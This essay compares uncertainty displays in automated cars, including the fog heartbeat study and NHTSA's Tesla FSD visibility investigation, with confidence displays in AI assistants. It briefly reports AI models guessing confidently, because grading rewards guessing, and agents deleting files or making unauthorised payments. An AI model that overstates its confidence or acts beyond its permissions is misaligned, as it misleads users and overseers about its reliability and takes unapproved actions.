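# Lessons from driving automation displays for confidence displays in AI assistants

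## What confidence displays do in cars and in AI assistants

A confidence display shows the user of an automated system how likely the system is to be right, using a number, a colour, a symbol, or words such as "I'm not sure". Researchers have tested such displays in cars since the 2000s, because a partly automated car can handle most of a journey well and then fail when the driver has stopped watching the road. Language-model systems such as ChatGPT and Claude now put far more people in a similar position. Their answers are often right but sometimes wrong, the wrong ones can read as smoothly as the right ones, and the user has to decide which to check. The driving research began much earlier, which raises the question of how much of it applies to AI assistants.

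In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues had 34 volunteers work at a search puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a British motorway. Some of the volunteers had a stylised heart on the instrument panel, and the others did not. The heart beat 50 times a minute in clear air and faster as fog thickened, up to 140 when visibility dropped to about 91 metres. The panel also turned red for half a second when the rate went up. If the automation failed, a sound and a visual warning gave the driver seven seconds before a collision. The researchers chose fog because its droplets scatter the pulses of lidar, the laser sensor many automated cars use, and because people new to such cars would see why fog makes the cars less reliable.

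A tenant might ask an AI system how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The answer gives sixty days, cites a statute, mentions an exception for short leases, and ends with "I'm not sure this applies in your city." The tenant can look up the statute, ask again, call an advice line, or rely on the sixty days and write to the landlord. Nothing on the screen shows whether the doubt applies to the sixty days, the exception, or both.

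### The vocabulary of the car and of the assistant

The heartbeat is an uncertainty indicator, a confidence display in a car that is always visible and changes with the situation. The seven-second warning is a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control, usually within seconds. An indicator lets the driver decide when to look up, whereas a takeover request does not. Waymo's taxis and Teslas running Full Self-Driving already have simpler displays similar to uncertainty indicators. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes their screens as showing a recognised animal as a dog, a cat or a deer and an ambiguous object as a white dot.

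How a driver should use this information depends on the level of automation. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard scale from the engineering society SAE, defines six levels, from none to full. Two matter most for confidence displays. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may look away but must take over on request. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "system drives". NHTSA also notes that Level 3 is not widely available to American buyers, which is presumably one reason so much research on it uses simulators.

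Conditional automation can look simpler from outside than it is. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) describes a hypothetical driver who is prompted to pause a film and look ahead as the car nears unfamiliar roadworks. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that the driver understands the road or is only complying with the prompt, and we can't tell which from the reply.

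SAE assigns the level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later. The driver's duties change with the level. Users therefore need mode awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, what it may do, and what remains for them to do. Losing track does not reduce their duties, and in SAE's scheme a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

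A language-model assistant answers requests in conversation, while an agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools and changing things in the world. An assistant's mistake does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent's mistake may already have taken effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give silently deleted files and unauthorised payments as examples. They also describe the confidence display that most people know best, the general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice stays the same whether the answer beside it is well supported or invented, so it is more like a warning in a car's manual than like the heartbeat.

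### Trust, reliance and the three parts of appropriate trust

Most later work takes its terms from Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation* (2004). *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes Lee and See's definition of trust as the most commonly adopted one. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the user's behaviour towards the system, whether accepting, checking or overriding it.

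How much people trust automation does not always match how much they use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. With an AI assistant, the reverse can happen when someone doubts an answer but pastes it in anyway because they have a meeting in five minutes. A display that lowered this person's trust a little further would not stop them from using the answer.

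Overreliance means accepting the system's output or action when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, then ran aground. For cars, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites a report by US crash investigators that named automation complacency as a major factor in the death of a pedestrian hit by a test vehicle. Lee and See call the opposite failure disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. A confidence display fails if it leads people to accept bad answers or reject good ones.

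So the aim is trust that fits the system, and Lee and See divide the fit into calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*, The Irish Times' 2024 reprint of a Financial Times column, describes a test-track study that Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo Cars, ran with employees. Alerts kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but almost 30 per cent still let the car drive straight into an object. They said afterwards that they had seen it and trusted the car to deal with it. Inattention cannot explain this, so it is a clear case of overtrust. A user of an AI assistant would make the same mistake if, after several good answers about tax, they filed a return based on the next answer without reading it, although the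 system gets one such question in five wrong.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in a system's capability. A driver whose trust barely changes between clear air and thick fog has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is about right on average. So does a user who trusts an assistant equally on an obscure court case and on the boiling point of water. Designers can make displays specifically to improve resolution. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a single symbol, an uncertain face, for unclear situations. Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat display shows degrees of uncertainty. They built it partly because they knew of no driving study that had tested Lee and See's suggestion that higher resolution makes trust more appropriate.

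Specificity concerns which part of the system a person trusts, and when. A driver with good functional specificity trusts the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but doubts its steering where the lane markings have worn away. Similarly, a user might trust an assistant's translation but check its citations. Temporal specificity means that trust adjusts from moment to moment as conditions change, such as when a car enters fog or a conversation moves from a common programming language to a rare one.

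The standing notice under a chatbot can at best correct the general level of a user's trust. It can't improve the resolution or specificity of that trust, which a person needs to choose which answer to check. Making people more suspicious is a poor substitute. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. One surprising result should not carry much weight, but it fits other findings that trusting people can be better at telling when trust is warranted.

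### From the system's estimate to the user's next decision

For a confidence display to help anyone, five things have to happen in order.

1. The system estimates its chance of error. One test of the estimate is statistical calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right: of all the answers that carry "80 per cent", four in five should be correct. Another is discrimination, or how well the signal separates right cases from wrong ones. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time and attaches "80 per cent" to every answer has perfect statistical calibration and no discrimination whatever.
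2. A display shows the estimate, either all the time or only past some threshold. A threshold brings misses (failures that brought no warning) and false alarms (warnings where nothing was wrong), and moving it to reduce one usually increases the other.
3. The user notices. Kunze and colleagues distinguish attention that people direct themselves from attention that a stimulus captures. The heartbeat depends mostly on the first kind, which is why they added the red flash. A driver also needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A glance at the instrument panel does not supply that.
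4. The user acts, by accepting, checking or overriding.
5. The outcome teaches the user something, both about the system and about whether its confidence display is worth heeding.

Lee and See's model is a loop. Information from the display shapes beliefs, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the automation, and the display then shows what the automation does. Kunze and colleagues' model is narrower, running from uncertainty information through trust and attention to situation awareness.

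A good result at one step does not show that the others work, and experiments seldom cover all five. In the fog study, the experimenters tied the heart rate to visibility, with the four fog densities corresponding to 50, 80, 110 and 140 beats a minute. The simulated car did not have to work out its own unreliability, so the first step was perfect by construction. The last step hardly came up, because the researchers had the automation fail only once in the 20-minute drive to stay closer to real failure rates. Their finding that the heartbeat led to safer takeovers but also a higher workload is therefore evidence about the middle steps.

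### Who has compared vehicles with AI

Some authors have applied automation scales to AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded automation from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation, through SAE's driving levels, to recent proposals for AI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE taxonomy to agents in 2025. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver, whose agent needs a go-ahead only in specified risky situations, is in much the same position as a driver under conditional automation. Mitchell and colleagues object that such descriptions leave out the mental demands of each role. The objection seems fair, because a scale can require a person to be ready to take over without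 giving any reason to think the person will be.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2024) builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" and draws four lessons about people, mainly from aviation. First, people are bad at staying vigilant. In a classic study, even motivated observers struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Second, people who have been out of the loop find it hard to take over, as the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 found in 1985, when their 747 plunged 30,000 feet after an engine failed on autopilot. Third, skills fade without use. Fourth, people tend to accept a machine's output without questioning it, which is known as automation bias. For AI systems, Sellen and Horvitz recommend well-calibrated confidence estimates that "guide, gate, and annotate output", with signs of uncertainty for the user. They also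 call for research into whether relaying such estimates is valuable, so their recommendation is best read as a promising hypothesis.

*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, is more pessimistic. It argues that self-driving cars and language models both guess statistically, fail in ways that are hard to predict, and cannot judge whether their own estimates are good enough. In its main example, from June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn and an oncoming car hit it. The robotaxi had stopped because its software predicted that the other car would turn, which was impossible at the other car's speed. If the essay's argument held in general, confidence displays would have no reliable estimate to show. But one crash cannot establish that much, and the language models the essay discusses are several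 generations old. Its observation about stopping has held up better. Self-driving cars stop when they cannot resolve their uncertainty, and this caution has blocked roads, sometimes for hours.

Press commentary has mostly focused on complacency. The Financial Times column presents half-automated driving as a warning to coders and doctors who are getting "co-pilots". It quotes Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who compares automation's effect on attention to "giving people a sedative". As a remedy, Ljung Aust and other safety experts favour keeping the driver steering while the automation helps in the background. Reports from office work describe similar problems. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) cites programmers who admitted to skimming AI-generated code they were meant to verify, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who must repeatedly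 give agents permission to continue.

Litt (2025), in *enough ai copilots we need ai huds*, recounts a different lesson from aviation, which the computer scientist Mark Weiser gave when he spoke against software agents at an MIT Media Lab event. To help a pilot avoid a collision, a computer acting as a copilot would yell "collision, go right and down!" Weiser preferred a cockpit that keeps the pilot aware of the surroundings all along, so that no one needs to yell. By that standard, the heartbeat display in the fog works like Weiser's cockpit, while an assistant that says "I'm not sure" is still acting as a copilot.

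All of these borrowings assume that supervising a car is much like supervising an AI assistant. The two may differ in three ways. First, drivers and people reading an assistant's answers may not learn of the system's errors equally quickly or equally often. Second, a takeover request puts the driver under time pressure that someone reading a paragraph about rent law doesn't face. Third, drivers mostly want to arrive safely, while people use assistants for purposes as varied as asking about a drug dose and getting a birthday poem.

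## Whether the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong

If a system doesn't detect that its estimate is unreliable, its confidence display looks the same as when everything is fine, and better colours or wording won't help. Most simulator studies, including Kunze and colleagues' fog study, avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the signal and it is always right. A car on a real road has to detect poor visibility from its own sensor data, and US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's cars can do that.

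### The investigation of Tesla's visibility detector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is partial automation despite its name, so the driver must watch the road throughout. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of how FSD performs in poor visibility. It had identified four reports of Teslas that crashed with FSD engaged after driving into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of the crashes, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, CBS News reported. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

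Tesla has repeatedly said that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. Relying on the driver is partly reasonable, because a driver who is watching the road can see a fog bank without help from the car. But the driver can't see how badly fog or a low sun affects the cameras. A driver shaded by a sun visor may see the road tolerably well while the camera image is washed out, and so may have no reason to think the car is in trouble.

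FSD depends on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, then developed a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see properly, and sent it to new and existing cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on a fatal crash in November 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

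By then the agency was looking at nine crashes, one of them fatal. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including Model S and X cars from 2016 onwards and Cybertrucks from 2023 onwards. The agency also began reviewing six more recent incidents that might be related. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the agency's last investigative step.

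NHTSA observed that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again did not detect the conditions or warned the driver too late to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

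NHTSA is still investigating the broader claim that the detector is defective and has not found that a safety defect exists. In the companion summary that opened the new stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA writes that the incidents "raise concerns" about the detector both as Tesla first released it and as later updated. The agency has not published in how many crashes the detector registered nothing and in how many it registered the problem late. These counts matter for the remedy, because missed conditions call for a better detector, while late alerts might only require a different rule about when to warn.

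There is little evidence on Tesla's update, and it comes from Tesla. The company's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so it presumably would not have changed the other six. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced a different kind of fix, a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that it said eliminates the degradation glare causes. NHTSA has since asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have it.

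We can't infer from nine crashes how often the detector misses. Crash reports leave out drives on which it warned in time and the driver took over, as well as drives on which it missed the fog but the road happened to be clear. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported because of gaps Tesla described in its data and labelling.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks for figures that would show whether the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The agency wants counts of true and false positives and negatives for two of Tesla's updates, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with the cut-off point and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, how long after that the alert and disengagement occur,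 and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

In its letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla studied how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. Tesla may have had a good reason, and NHTSA does not claim in the letter that the change contributed to any crash. The change made no difference where the car detected no problem, but it could matter where the car did detect one, since a driver looking out of the window can hear a chime but may not notice a yellow symbol.

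NHTSA writes that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. The agency lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that will take the absence of an alert as confirmation that FSD can handle the current conditions.

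Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including the full list of driver alerts and the confidence values that trigger those alerts. The answer about the alert's colour and chime and the one giving the detector's error counts were still due on 12 August. By early December 2026 there had been no news of a recall or of the case closing.

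The investigation has also returned to Tesla's decision to drop radar. NHTSA now wants everything related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already handed over, because it appears relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. A detector that uses only the cameras' own pictures to judge whether they are clear can miss a bad one, because a washed-out image of a road with a car on it can look a lot like an image of an empty road. Radar has other weaknesses, but glare doesn't affect it, so a disagreement between radar and cameras would be a clue that the cameras alone can't supply. It is unknown whether radar would have prevented any of these nine crashes.

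### Where an assistant's confidence comes from

An AI assistant has no camera lens that fog can cover, so its developers have to estimate its reliability from other sources, of which there are four main ones.

The confidence estimate that takes the least computation comes from the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This can understate the model's confidence in a claim, because the same claim can be worded in several ways. Suppose the assistant that advised the tenant about rent would write "sixty days" with probability 0.5 and "60 days" with probability 0.4. The two wordings give the same answer a combined probability of 0.9, but each looks doubtful alone.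 A model can also give a high probability to a fluent sentence that is false.

Agreement between repeated answers gets round the wording problem. The developer has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and groups the answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the spread with

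H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If all ten answers give sixty days, H is zero. If six give sixty days, three give thirty and one gives ninety, H is about 0.9, and the tenant should look up the statute. The method needs several answers for each one the user sees, which makes it slower and more expensive. It also catches only errors that vary. Farquhar and colleagues aim it at arbitrary errors, where the model gives a different wrong answer each time, and a model that has learned a falsehood from its training data will repeat it ten times out of ten.

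A developer can also have the model state its confidence, in words or as a number. For models trained as chat assistants, this can work better than reading the token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence typically matched the models' actual accuracy more closely on three sets of factual questions. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that the models tested mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 per cent, usually in multiples of five, much as people do in conversation. The stated figure is itself generated text, and is not guaranteed to reflect any calculation behind the answer.

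The remaining option is a separate error detector, which may be a second model that compares the answer with retrieved documents, or a small classifier that developers train on the first model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. The predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training but carried over only partly to new kinds, where they were less well calibrated. An error detector is the assistant's nearest equivalent to Tesla's visibility detector. NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in its training data, and the same sort of question is worth asking about the assistant's detector.

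Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence all come from the model that produced the answer, much as Tesla's detector relies on the same cameras. If the model has learned something false, all three can indicate high confidence in a wrong answer. Outside checks, such as searching the web, querying a database or running the code, are more likely to expose such errors. They can also fail, for example when a search returns a page with the same mistake as the training data.

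### Statistical calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of statistical calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made standard for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent and 90 to 100 per cent. Within each bin m, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right, then averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

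ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

In a set of 100 answers, a model attaches "90 per cent" confidence to 50 and gets 40 of them right, which is 80 per cent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It attaches "60 per cent" to the other 50 and gets 30 right, so the gap is zero. Each group is half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

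A model can get a perfect ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. If it gets 90 of 100 answers right and labels each one "90 per cent", all the answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. Testers therefore use a second measure, AUROC, to check whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 1 and coin-tossing scores 0.5. The constant "90 per cent" label also scores 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

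The opposite case is easier to fix. Suppose the same model attaches "60 per cent" to all 90 right answers and "55 per cent" to all ten wrong ones. The numbers are badly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.42, but the AUROC is a perfect 1. A developer who noticed the pattern could relabel the two groups and get an excellent display. Relabelling can't fix the constant signal, because it contains no information about which answers are wrong. Discrimination is therefore harder to add than calibration, and a low ECE on its own is weak evidence that a display will help users decide what to check.

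A model with a low ECE can also be poorly calibrated for particular users. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and the model gets all the easy ones and 80 per cent of the hard ones right. If it reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero. But a lawyer who asks it only hard questions will find errors in 20 per cent of the answers, twice the rate the label implies.

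Turning a model into a product can also make its statistical calibration worse. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions, which avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single letter. The ECE of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.007 before the training that turned it into a chat assistant to 0.074 afterwards. GPT-4 is now very old, and the result may not hold for current models, but it shows that a model can have good estimates before this training and worse ones in the version people use.

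### How well confidence tracks accuracy

Models tested in 2025 were poorly calibrated on hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave models a large set of expert-level questions and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent with each answer. Most models got fewer than one in ten right, and all had a calibration error above 70 per cent, on a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. They were nearly always sure of their answers, even though nearly all the answers were wrong. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat because it included only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which tends to select questions that models get wrong confidently. The models have also been superseded several times, so the figure is best read as a measure of how bad calibration can get at the edge of a model's knowledge.

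Part of the explanation may be how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They suggest announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t at 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so a model that is right with probability p expects p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than the zero for "I don't know" only if p is above 0.9. A model that could accurately estimate its chance of being right would then score best by answering when that chance was above t and responding "I don't know" when it was below.

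OpenAI's post introducing that paper shows what grading by accuracy alone hides. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent, so ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini got 75 per cent wrong and declined to answer 1 per cent, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26 per cent wrong and declined 52 per cent, which makes it far safer for someone who can't check the answers.

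Leading models still differ greatly in how well they can tell when they are likely to be wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model could not answer correctly on its AA-Omniscience test and reports the percentage on which the model guessed anyway, which the firm calls the hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

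A rate of 59 per cent means that the model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 59 per cent of the questions it didn't get right. It doesn't mean that 59 per cent of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The one with a 59 per cent rate gives about 24 wrong answers and declines the other 16 questions, so a little over a quarter of its answers are wrong. The one with a 4 per cent rate gives about two wrong answers and declines the rest, so under 3 per cent of its answers are wrong, and a user has strong evidence that any answer it gives is right.

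The rate counts misses, where the model should have declined to answer and didn't, but not false alarms, where it declined a question it would have got right. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero, so the Gemini figures are impressive only alongside good accuracy. The test also measures only whether models answer or decline. A model with a high rate might still report lower confidence in its guesses if someone asked for a number.

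Users of agents need to know whether the whole task will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had models predict their own success on coding tasks. All were overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling them apart, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one generation to the next. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as the work went on.

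That last result is surprising, since an agent halfway through a job has more information than it had at the start. The model may be treating the record of its work as evidence of success because it looks like progress. Agents do have an advantage over an assistant answering from memory, because they can often test their work by running the code or reopening the file they have just changed. A passing test is better evidence than a stated confidence, at least if the test covers what the user wanted. As with the other results from 2025, later models may do better.

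### What a missing flag means

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and ten are wrong. An error detector flags six of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 85 | 4.7% |
| All answers | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

The detector is useful because a user who checks only the 15 flagged answers catches six errors, whereas checking 15 at random would catch one or two. But a user who rejects every flagged answer discards nine correct answers along with the six wrong ones. An unflagged answer still has about a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 per cent for answers overall, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the answer is for. Changing the detector's threshold would reduce either missed errors or false alarms but increase the other, and the best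 setting depends on how much interruptions disrupt the user.

An unflagged answer is also more likely to be wrong when the questions are harder. Suppose 30 answers in 100 are wrong. The same detector, which catches 60 per cent of wrong answers and flags 10 per cent of right ones, would flag 18 wrong answers and seven right ones. Of the 75 unflagged answers, 12 would be wrong, or 16 per cent. That is more than three times the earlier rate, yet an unflagged answer looks the same to the user. The detector may also do worse on unfamiliar material, which would push the figure higher.

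Users may naturally assume that the system has checked an unflagged answer and found it correct, but the system may have no means of detecting that kind of error. This is why NHTSA's question about the conditions that Tesla's detector cannot recognise is important. A driver in low sun with no alert on the screen can't tell whether the cameras are fine or the detector has missed the glare. Occasional warnings may make this worse, because they show that the system does warn sometimes. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found a similar effect with news, where warnings on some false headlines made people think the headlines without warnings were more accurate.

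Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 20 unflagged steps, each with the 4.7 per cent chance of error from the table, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.953²⁰, or about 62 per cent. This assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but often they aren't, because an early misunderstanding can cause errors in later steps. When errors cluster like this, more runs have no errors, and the runs that do go wrong contain more of them. Either way, 20 unflagged steps don't mean that the whole task has a 95 per cent chance of being right.

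## What drivers do with a continuous uncertainty indicator

A good estimate of uncertainty helps only if the driver notices and acts on it. Simulator experiments since 2013 have mostly found that drivers who can see the car's uncertainty keep a larger margin when there is a risk of collision. The findings on trust and attention are less consistent, but they matter more for designing similar displays for AI assistants.

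### A face and seven bars

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath gave drivers of a highly automated simulated car other tasks to do. In unclear situations, some drivers saw a confused face with its palms held out, while the others saw no symbol. Every driver experienced both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. They also had better situation awareness and understood better that the automation could fail, yet they rated it higher for trust and acceptance.

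In *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, Heesen and Baumann (2013) compared uncertainty information with conventional alarms, which is a harder test than comparing it with no information. Their 50 participants understood the system better with the uncertainty information. Heesen and Baumann call the resulting trust "adjusted", which could mean that it rose or fell.

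In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a display of seven bars that filled up as the car's confidence rose. Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, compare them to the signal bars on a mobile phone. In the experiment, 59 drivers travelled through simulated snow, some with the bars and some without. Those with the bars trusted the car less. They also spent more time looking away from the road, but took over faster when they had to.

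A good indicator should let drivers look away more and still take over faster, since they can relax when the bars are full and look up when they empty. Whether this is desirable depends on the level of automation. Under conditional automation, the bars would simply make looking away safer. But Krüger and colleagues describe the simulated car as Level 2. In a real Level 2 car, an indicator with this effect would encourage drivers to neglect their duty to watch the road and leave them relying on the bars to show every hazard.

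### The heartbeat in the fog

Kunze and colleagues' study of a heartbeat display measured more than the earlier studies did and provides the best evidence that drivers can follow a signal with several levels. During the drive, the experimenter repeatedly asked drivers to rate, as a percentage, how much they currently trusted the car to drive safely. Among drivers with the display, trust fell by about 16 percentage points with each of the three steps from clear air to the thickest fog, while it barely changed among those without it.

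The drivers' work on search puzzles followed the same pattern. With the heart on the panel, they solved about three and a half fewer puzzles a minute for each step up in fog, while the control group's rate barely changed. Eye tracking covered the last 80 seconds before the takeover request, with 40 seconds of clear conditions followed by 40 in the thickest fog. When the fog came, drivers with the heart shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time to the road, mostly from the puzzle. The control group's attention didn't change significantly.

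Yet both groups saw equally thick fog, and the experimenters had told all the drivers that the automation could fail. So the heart display presumably helped drivers connect the fog with the car's reliability, which they did not do by themselves. Some of the effect may also have come from the briefing, because only the drivers who had the display heard an explanation of it. A third group that heard the same explanation but had no heart display would have shown whether the moving display was needed.

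To measure situation awareness, Kunze and colleagues froze the simulation without warning, blanked the screens and asked drivers about the surrounding traffic. Drivers who had the heart display got 46 of 68 answers right, and the control group got 33 of 68. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that p-value implies, because the test treats each group's 68 answers as independent when each driver gave four of them.

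The failure came when the car approached a stopped vehicle while another car was passing on the right. The minimum time to collision, a measure of how close each driver came to hitting something, averaged 2.77 seconds with the heart and 1.64 without. Drivers without the heart also swerved harder, with a maximum sideways acceleration of 2.45 metres per second squared against 1.64. Drivers first touched the controls after 2.09 seconds with the heart and 2.36 without, which was not a significant difference. The heart therefore seems to have helped more because drivers already knew what was around them than because they reacted faster.

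### What the indicator costs

These benefits required more effort from drivers. On a seven-point scale, those with the heart rated their effort at 5.53, compared with 3.71 in the control group. The other five items on the workload questionnaire, including frustration, showed no significant difference, so the uncertainty itself does not seem to have upset anyone. In interviews, the drivers particularly disliked having to keep checking the heart for changes. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12 per cent of their viewing time looking at it and not at the road.

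Drivers with the indicator also solved fewer puzzles than the control group in clear air, when the displayed heart beat at its slowest to show that all was well. Drivers have to look at the indicator to learn that nothing has changed, so it takes up attention even then. They still had to check it despite the red flash. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up the effort over longer use, particularly if the car was performing safely.

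One remedy is a signal that drivers can notice without looking directly at it. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, built a display for the edge of the driver's vision. It required fewer glances and less effort than the heart display, and the benefits for trust and driving remained. According to Krüger and colleagues, it also used vibration, but only for the highest level of uncertainty. Kunze warns that more detailed information may increase workload again. He also tested separate uncertainty signals for different driving functions, which should help with what Lee and See call specificity, and found that workload was the main concern.

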